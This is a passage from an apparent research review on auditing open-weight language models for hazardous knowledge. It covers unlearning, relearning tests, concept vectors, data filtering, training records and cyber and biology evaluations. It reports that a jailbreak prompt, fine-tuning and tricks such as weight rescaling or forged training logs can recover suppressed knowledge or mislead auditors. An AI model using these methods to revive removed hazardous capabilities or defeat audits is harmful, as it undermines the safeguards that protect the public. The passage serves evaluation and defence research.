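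| Unlearned model | Target | Questions flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The model closest to a hazardous-knowledge audit has the lowest rate. This is surprising, because RMU's single target direction should suit a method that looks for strong channels. The rate may be low because RMU also misdirects some harmless text, which would widen the normal range and hide the hazardous questions within it.

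These rates depend on asking the model about the right topic. An auditor who didn't know the topic could instead read the ordinary conversations that best match the directions, as in the audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. When the team did this for the unlearned models, many of the top conversations for the WHP model were about Harry Potter. The top conversations for the other two models included nonsense replies to prompts about the content they were supposed to have lost.

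Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to recover some of the erased knowledge. For Zephyr-RMU, they report recovering 77% of the original performance on WMDP's biology questions and 39% on its cybersecurity questions, with little effect on general knowledge. These are presumably shares of the score lost to unlearning, since a small model that guesses among four options would keep more than 39% of its original cybersecurity score. The recovery shows that RMU left much of the biology knowledge in the weights, and a stronger method might have recovered more. Recovery worked least well on the WHP model, perhaps because its training changed the knowledge more deeply, or perhaps only because the method suited it badly.

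### Vectors tied to a concept

A more direct check is to find the weights associated with a topic and measure how much unlearning changed them. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this, ConceptVectors. It uses the word lists of the MLP value vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which have 352,256 such vectors each.

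The team discarded 30% of the vectors with a simple score and had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 words of each remaining vector expressed one concept. They then reviewed the best candidates by hand. The top words for one Llama vector included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". To check that a vector affected the model's answers about its concept, they added random noise to it and asked the model about that concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the rest stayed similar. This removed 19% of the candidates in Llama and 27% in OLMo, leaving 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

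Once an auditor has such a vector, the test does not require running the model. The auditor measures the cosine similarity between the vector before and after unlearning, and the Jaccard similarity between the two lists of 200 words. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. If 198 words stay the same, the score is 198/202, or 0.98.

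The table gives some of the results for Llama. The last two columns show how closely the model's answers matched its original ones, where 1 means identical. MEMIT edits selected MLP matrices. "Needle" is a reference method that damages only the concept vector, first with noise and then with gradient ascent.

| Method | Word-list similarity | Cosine similarity | Answers on the erased concept | Answers on other concepts |
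|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT, maximum-entropy version | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient ascent and NPO greatly changed the answers but left the concept vectors almost untouched. Even when the team let NPO change only the matrices that contain these vectors, the word-list similarity was 0.983. The methods also damaged answers about other concepts, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably a general loss of ability. The conference version, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), also concludes that existing methods mostly suppress concept vectors while the model is running.

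Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how strongly the concept neurons responded to questions about ten concepts. The average response was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient ascent with a retain term and 1.42 after unlearning with direct preference optimization. One type of jailbreak prompt, written to bypass safeguards, raised the averages for the two unlearned models to 3.14 and 2.16, respectively. The value vectors were still available, and unlearning had mainly made the models use them less. Lee and colleagues cite separate evidence that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how strongly neurons in the final layers respond but not their value vectors.

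The main objection to the test is that it assumes knowledge is localized. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with a clear vector, and they acknowledge that other parts of the model may contain the same knowledge. Their Needle results support the objection. Damaging the vector erased almost all of its word list, but answers about the concept still scored 0.462, compared with 0.534 for unrelated concepts. A developer could therefore pass this test by changing one vector while leaving much of the knowledge in place.

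Failing the test is more informative but also inconclusive. Knowledge could depend on links between many neurons, and unlearning could break those links without changing what any single neuron writes. Both Lee, Hwang and colleagues and the LACUNA experiments showed that successful suppression depends little on which weights change. For hazardous knowledge, an auditor would first have to find suitable vectors in the original model, and a laboratory procedure may have no vector of its own.

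### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns. Since at least 2020, researchers have measured how fast models relearn erased data. However, the fine-tuning may itself teach the model the facts being tested.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts. The developer trains the model to unlearn all of them, and the tester then retrains it on one part and asks about the rest. If the facts are independent, knowing the date of one event does not help the model date another. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, but it can't supply the held-out dates, so any improvement on those questions must come from information that was still in the weights.

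They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, using the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions grouped by subject, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used four groups of 157 questions for training and a fifth for measurement. Their recovery rate is

recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

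For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They also retrained the RMU model that the WMDP team had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. For example, if the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers 88% of that, the unlearned model scores 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%. That would still be strong evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge.

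The result was different for facts the team had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient ascent with a retain term and training on wrong answers both had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, these lower rates are close to what a model that had never learned them could achieve. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

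The test can miss hidden knowledge if unlearning hid each fact separately, in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case. They ensured that people's birthdays stayed in layers the unlearning could not change, then made the model withhold some birthdays but give others. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The method also needs independent facts, so it is poorly suited to skills such as writing exploits, which can't be split into unrelated parts.

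### The model that never had the knowledge

A model may relearn material quickly even if unlearning removed the knowledge. A capable model may pick up a new fact quickly because it already understands the field, and further training may simply teach it to answer in the right format. The tester therefore needs a control, a similar model that never learned the material and receives the same retraining. The evidence of surviving knowledge is how much more the unlearned model improves than the control.

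Deeb and Roger ran one such control on the random birthdays. After training on four of the five groups, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the fifth, so learning some of the birthdays helped little with guessing the others.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They tried to make a classifier forget some unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, then returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained none of them. A classifier retrained from scratch without the pictures stayed at 50%. With typical pictures, the unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike, because a classifier can recognize an ordinary airplane without having seen that photo. A test on typical pictures therefore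 could not have shown whether the unlearning worked.

Chen and colleagues make the same comparison for language models on TOFU. Their measure, extraction strength, is the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning.

| Model | Before further training | After training on retain data | After training on forget and retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, never taught the facts | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
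| Llama 1B, NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| Llama 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3B, never taught the facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3B, NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |

Before further training, the 3B model treated with RMU scored lower than the control, which had never learned the facts, so a behavioural test would have suggested that the treated model had forgotten them completely. Training both models in the same way then raised the treated model's score to 0.755 and the control's to only 0.082. The training was evidently too brief to teach the answers from scratch, so most of the treated model's gain came from knowledge that RMU had not removed.

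Lee and colleagues build the control into their scoring. If one round of relearning changes a measure by Δ_unlearned in the unlearned model and by Δ_control in a model that never had the data, they calculate

*R* = 1 − |Δ_unlearned − Δ_control| / (|Δ_unlearned| + |Δ_control|)

This value is 1 when both models change equally and falls towards 0 as their changes diverge. The team trained 30 models with the forget data and 30 without it, then tested how well 20 measures distinguished the two groups. Their own measure, which transfers internal states from the unlearned model into the original and tests whether the original can still recover the facts from them, had an AUROC of 0.971. All 20 measures required running a model or calculating its gradients on data, so the comparison gives no evidence about static inspection.

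*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), is the broadest study of recovery, but its main experiments lack such a control. The team trained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to unlearn 100 successive batches of scientific abstracts and code, then fine-tuned it on the same material. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Unlearning method and strength | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after relearning |
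|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, moderate | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| NPO, moderate | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, aggressive | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

Some of the recovery on the forget set could be new learning, since the team trained the model on exactly that data. The retain scores are better evidence because they returned to almost their original level even though the relearning data did not include the retain set. The moderate treatments must therefore have left most of the model's abilities intact. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its internal states largely the same.

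Aggressive gradient ascent prevented recovery, but only by destroying the model. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to make targeted forgetting last. It changes only the weights it identifies as influential. It reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised that to only 31.5%. However, the method also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 14.1 points, and the team had deliberately weakened the relearning. In their main experiments, relearning on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance.

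Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate recovery too. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearned models. For one of the methods, general knowledge also improved, so the gain may not have been specific to the hazardous material. The researchers examined the recovered answers and found that only 40 to 47% appeared genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

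A slow recovery can be equally misleading. In a gated MLP, multiplying a neuron's row of *W*_up by 100 and dividing its value vector by 100 leaves every answer the same but greatly changes the effect of a training step of a given size. A developer could use such changes to make fine-tuning unstable without removing any knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives such symmetries as a reason that recovery speed can vary while the information stays fixed. It also constructs an example in which a model trained without any of the data recovers in a single step, so a model may contain no trace of the data and still offer no protection against fine-tuning. Testers can reduce the risk of being misled by a slow recovery by trying many training settings, as Deeb and Roger did when they fully recovered the accuracy of a model designed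 to resist fine-tuning.

The control is hardest to obtain for hazardous knowledge, where it matters most. Researchers can easily leave invented authors out of a fine-tuning run, but a control for WMDP would have to be a large model that never learned the hazardous material in pretraining. Models trained on filtered data could serve as controls if they otherwise matched the audited model. Without such a control, testers have to assume that the facts are independent of each other, which is seldom true of questions in a single scientific field.

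### Predicting relearning from the weights

Relearning tests take a lot of compute, so a static measure that predicted their results would be useful. The obvious candidate is the distance between the original and unlearned weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that this distance predicted resistance to relearning in their image classifiers, and they designed more resistant unlearning methods that move the weights further from the originals.

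They also found a link with linear mode connectivity, which tests the models on the straight line between two sets of weights. If performance stays good along the whole line, the two models probably solve the task in similar ways. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, conclude from this kind of evidence that most approximate unlearning methods work through different mechanisms than retraining without the data. But an auditor has to run the intermediate models on data to measure connectivity, so only the distance can be computed from the weights alone.

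For language models, the distance is a weak predictor. Chen and colleagues compared it with a measure of their own, the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG. For each weight, FRAG estimates whether the weight matters more for forget text or for retain text. It does so by multiplying the weight's size by the ratio of its average input on the two kinds of text. If *F* and *R* are the resulting lists of importance for forget and retain text, and *D* is the list of squared weight changes, then

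FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

A high score means that unlearning concentrated on weights used mainly for the forgotten material. Other text gives those weights inputs close to zero, so fine-tuning on it hardly changes them and should leave the edit in place.

The table shows the rank correlation, across 30 TOFU models, between each measure and how much the models recovered after training on forget and retain data. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect prediction. The team had also designed a pruning method on the same principle as FRAG, so they repeated the analysis without the models pruned this way.

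| Models | Distance, all | Distance, without the team's method | FRAG, all | FRAG, without the team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3B | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

A correlation of −0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in the rankings, and with 30 models, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in 20. In the 3B models, an older pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did, but the pruned models recovered slightly more of the facts. An uploader could also increase the distance as much as they liked by shuffling the neurons, without making the knowledge harder to relearn.

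FRAG predicts recovery much better, but it requires running the original model on both kinds of text to measure the inputs. It also mainly separates pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change all the weights slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks these other methods only coarsely. In their averages, RMU had a higher FRAG than NPO or either form of gradient ascent at both model sizes, yet RMU allowed the most recovery.

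Evidence on hazardous knowledge is limited to three unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, which Chen and colleagues tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU had cut accuracy from 58.3% to 47.9%, and training on retain data alone raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. The two pruned models did not recover, but the one made with the team's own method had also lost 12 points on general knowledge. The distance and FRAG both correctly ranked RMU as the least durable of the three, but three models are too few to show whether either measure would work on other models.

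## Whether weights can prove that knowledge is absent

A developer who has filtered a model's training data or applied unlearning after training may claim that the model contains no knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. An auditor can refute the claim with one convincing piece of evidence that the knowledge is present, but to confirm the claim, the auditor has to rule out every way the weights might encode the knowledge, including ways nobody has thought to look for.

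A search that finds nothing may simply have failed. How much it tells the auditor depends on the miss rate *m*, the chance that the search finds nothing in a model that has the knowledge. If *p* is the probability beforehand that the model has the knowledge, and the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(knowledge present | nothing found) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has the knowledge is 90% before the search, which is plausible for a large general model. If the search misses 1% of cases, finding nothing lowers the probability to 8%. If it misses half of them, the probability only falls to 82%.

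Nobody has measured this miss rate for any static method on hazardous knowledge in language models. The closest figures come from screening image adapters, where the method had no misses, but the samples were too small to rule out true miss rates of 4 to 15%. Misses do happen. For example, the weight comparison found no trace of the political texts in OLMo's fine-tuning data.

### How much room the knowledge needs

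An auditor could avoid searching altogether by showing that the knowledge would not fit in the model. This requires an estimate of how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew the details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. There were 200 possible birth cities, for example, so learning one person's city takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer come to about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li increased the number of people until the models could learn no more, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits of facts.

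English text contains roughly 1 bit of information per character, because a good predictor can guess most of each word from the text before it. The information theorist Claude Shannon first estimated this from people's guesses, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gets a consistent figure from a language model. A thousand pages of 3,000 characters each therefore need about 3 million bits, or 0.02% of what the 7-billion-parameter model can hold.

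The figure of 1 bit per character is approximate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that models' predictions keep improving as the preceding text grows to around 10,000 characters, so long documents may need fewer bits per character. Technical papers full of rare names may need more. Even uncompressed, at 8 bits per character, the thousand pages would take up only 0.17% of the model's capacity.

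Other estimates of capacity lead to the same conclusion. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which leave a model nothing to learn except the sequences. The amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a smaller capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in experiments with random labels.

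Allen-Zhu and Li also found conditions that reduce capacity. Their models stored 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, but only 1 bit after 100 exposures. Rounding the finished weights to 4 bits each lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The largest loss came from mixing the biographies with seven times as much useless text, which cut the capacity at 100 exposures by a factor of 20. The table applies all these rates to a model with 7 billion parameters.

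| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Share needed for 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 0.01% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits | 0.02% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits | 0.04% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 5.5 billion bits | 0.05% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits | 0.06% |
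| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures with useless text | 0.05 | 350 million bits | 0.9% |

A model's size therefore can't rule out hazardous knowledge in any case that matters to an audit. At 2 bits per parameter, only a model with fewer than 1.5 million parameters would be too small to hold the thousand pages. Even a LoRA adapter could be large enough. An adapter of width 16 on four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has about 17 million parameters. If adapters store facts at the same rate as whole models, this one could hold the thousand pages eleven times over.

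A model's capacity limits how much it can store in total. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 0.002 bits for each of those tokens, while an average token of English contains between 3 and 4 bits. The model must therefore lack the exact wording of more than 99.9% of its training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. But these limits don't show which texts or facts are missing, and the model could easily have kept a few thousand pages of hazardous material.

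### The same weights from different data

Another approach is to show that the model never trained on the hazardous material. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights cannot prove this, because training with and without a given document can produce identical weights.

Their argument depends on how training works. Each step processes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. Suppose a batch contains two documents, one about a nerve agent, and they would change a certain weight by 1 and 5. The weight changes by 3. Two harmless documents that would change it by 2 and 4 have exactly the same effect. A real model has billions of weights to match at once, but large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If *g* is the update from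 a batch of *b* examples, μ the average update over all the data, and σ² the variance for a single example, then

P(‖*g* − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (*b*ε²)

With large enough batches, nearly every update is close to μ, so one batch can stand in for another.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one that produced the most similar weights. With 1,000 images per batch, the two sets of weights were only about 0.000001 apart. Even with replacements drawn from a sixtieth of the data, the distance stayed below 0.0001. The distances were small partly because the learning rate was 0.01, which makes each one a hundredth of the difference between the batches' average gradients.

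This may not extend well to hazardous documents. The proof assumes that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution, and handwritten sevens are much alike. But a paper on an unusual laboratory method may have no harmless substitute that would change the weights in the same way, and hiding thousands of such papers would require many substitutes. The researchers did not test language models.

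This conclusion matters most to someone who wants a company to delete their personal data, because that person's complaint is about what data the company used. An auditor of hazardous knowledge wants to know what the model can do now, and two models with identical weights give the same answers and pose the same danger, even if their training histories differ. The result therefore prevents the auditor from proving that knowledge is absent by reading the training history from the weights, but it does not rule out proving it in other ways.

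Running the model would not reliably reveal that history either. Morris and colleagues tested membership inference, which uses how well a model predicts a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. They found that success depends on the ratio of model capacity to data, and their formula predicted the results fairly well for new models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For current models, which developers train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that membership inference will do no better than chance on an average text. Unusual or often repeated documents may be easier to detect.

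*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also concludes that auditors generally cannot check whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the data. It instead proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs. This condition concerns the model's present behaviour, but checking it requires running the model.

A model's weights determine what it knows now, but static methods examine only selected patterns in them. Cryptographic results also show that no efficient inspection can find certain planted behaviours.

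### Filtering the training data

The best evidence of absence comes from controlling what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in how their training data was filtered. The filtering was meant to prevent the models from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

The filter has two stages. The first looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers related to WMDP's questions. Any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main corpus, goes to the second stage, where a small classifier estimates whether the content is hazardous. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the first stage flags. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but uses both stages for the last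 50 billion. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues also corrected the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and three language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers removed those 405 questions from their multiple-choice test. In a second version, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

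| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The second version suggests that the filtered models know almost none of the answers. On multiple choice, however, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. With 868 questions, chance could explain the difference between the two filters, but not a score nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. The models may be using clues in the options or ruling out wrong answers with ordinary biology. The scores alone do not show that the hazardous knowledge is completely absent.

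Further training provides stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of papers related to the test, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. If the filtered models had only suppressed the knowledge, unrelated training would probably have brought some of it back, as it often does after unlearning.

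O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect collecting suitable text to be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A model can also get knowledge from the prompt that its weights lack. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Proving that the weights lack this knowledge would therefore not show that the model is useless to someone who already has the papers or connects the model to a search engine.

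O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so researchers can also use them to test static methods. The weight-reading experiments lacked models like these, which differ in whether their training data covered a hazardous subject. Researchers could run a topic search on the filtered and unfiltered versions and see whether it distinguishes them. But a few related models on one subject are not enough to measure a miss rate. And because the filter removes documents with technical terms, the search might detect only the missing vocabulary.

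### Confining knowledge to removable weights

If a filter misses hazardous documents, the model can learn from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by directing hazardous knowledge into weights that the developer can delete afterwards. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. When the model trains on a document labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights can change. On some of the documents labelled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off so the model learns to work without them. Training on all other documents updates the whole model normally. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

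LACUNA had also forced facts into chosen weights, but Shilov and colleagues studied what happens to hazardous documents that nobody has labelled. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Measurements of the training updates suggest that little Spanish leaked into the other weights because, once the reserved weights have started to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. The leakage was also smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

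The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared it with models trained on filtered data and with one treated with RMU. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
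| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model trained with gradient masking was slightly worse at predicting other subjects, so some of its resistance to relearning biology might be due to being weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model stopped early at the same general performance, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. Gradient masking therefore seems to have removed biology about as thoroughly as ordinary filtering. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

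These experiments differ greatly from an audit for hazardous knowledge. The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the team measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up nearly 4% of the training data, probably a much larger share than dangerous material would.

An auditor can check by static inspection that the reserved weights are zero, which could be one piece of evidence. But anyone can set neurons to zero, and the zeros do not show what those neurons contained or how much leaked into the rest of the model. A developer who kept the version from before the deletion could let the auditor test both.

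### Records an auditor could trust

With either approach, the auditor has to trust the developer's account of training unless there are records to check it against. Published accounts are usually too vague to check. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but that none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result. These details matter because filtering does not always work, and Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

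To judge a filter, an auditor would need its rules, its thresholds and the documents it kept. Even a good filter can miss many hazardous documents. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of those in a test set. At that rate, a filter would miss 2,000 hazardous documents in a corpus that contained 100,000. The rate could be lower on the open web, since the hazardous documents in the test set were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

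The records would have to cover every stage of training, including the training of any earlier model the developer started from. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this would include the records for K3. For gradient masking, the auditor would also need the label given to each document and the positions of the reserved weights.

The auditor then has to confirm that these records belong to the published weights. One method, called proof of learning, uses a log of the data in each batch, the training settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor repeats selected steps and checks that they lead to the next saved copy. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could train on the forbidden data and then replace the incriminating batches in the log with harmless ones that have nearly the same effect. A rule against changing the log would not help, because the developer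 could write a new log.

Thudi and colleagues recommend combining verifiable computation, which would prove what data a calculation used, with controls on where the data came from. A developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the corpus and batch order with a third party before training. Any batches substituted afterwards would not match the fingerprint, but a developer who had secretly trained the model first could still deposit a fingerprint of a forged version.

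Even perfect training records would show only what the model trained on, not everything it learned. Casper and colleagues say it is an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. They also question how well filtering can work when dangerous and useful skills overlap, as in cybersecurity. A model trained on documents about defending software might learn how to attack it.

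## What tests that run the model show

The direct way to test a model for hazardous knowledge is to give it a task that requires that knowledge and see whether it succeeds. Government testers and developers already audit open-weight models this way, without needing to know which weights hold the knowledge. However, they must get the model to perform at its best, which is difficult.

### Question sets, long tasks and expert comparison

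A behavioural audit usually starts with questions that a computer can mark, such as WMDP, followed by longer tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. Evaluators often give the same tests to human experts, because a score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would get. They ultimately want to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

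Standards for this work are still at an early stage. In November 2026 the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". An earlier NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that a computer runs and marks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers report what each chemical or biological evaluation tests, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

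CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an official audit of a Chinese model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. To test hacking ability, it relied mainly on two benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each of 41 flaws, and its score is the share of 16 possible capabilities it achieves. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

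| Model | Weights public? | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, reached the same conclusion. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks and one released seven months earlier on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

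Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completely took over the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. But the network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems.

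GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the test set-up.

The most recent tests are of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

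Results on biology are harder to interpret. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. The benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so detailed wrong answers would score as well as detailed correct ones.

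### Fine-tuning to draw out what a model can do

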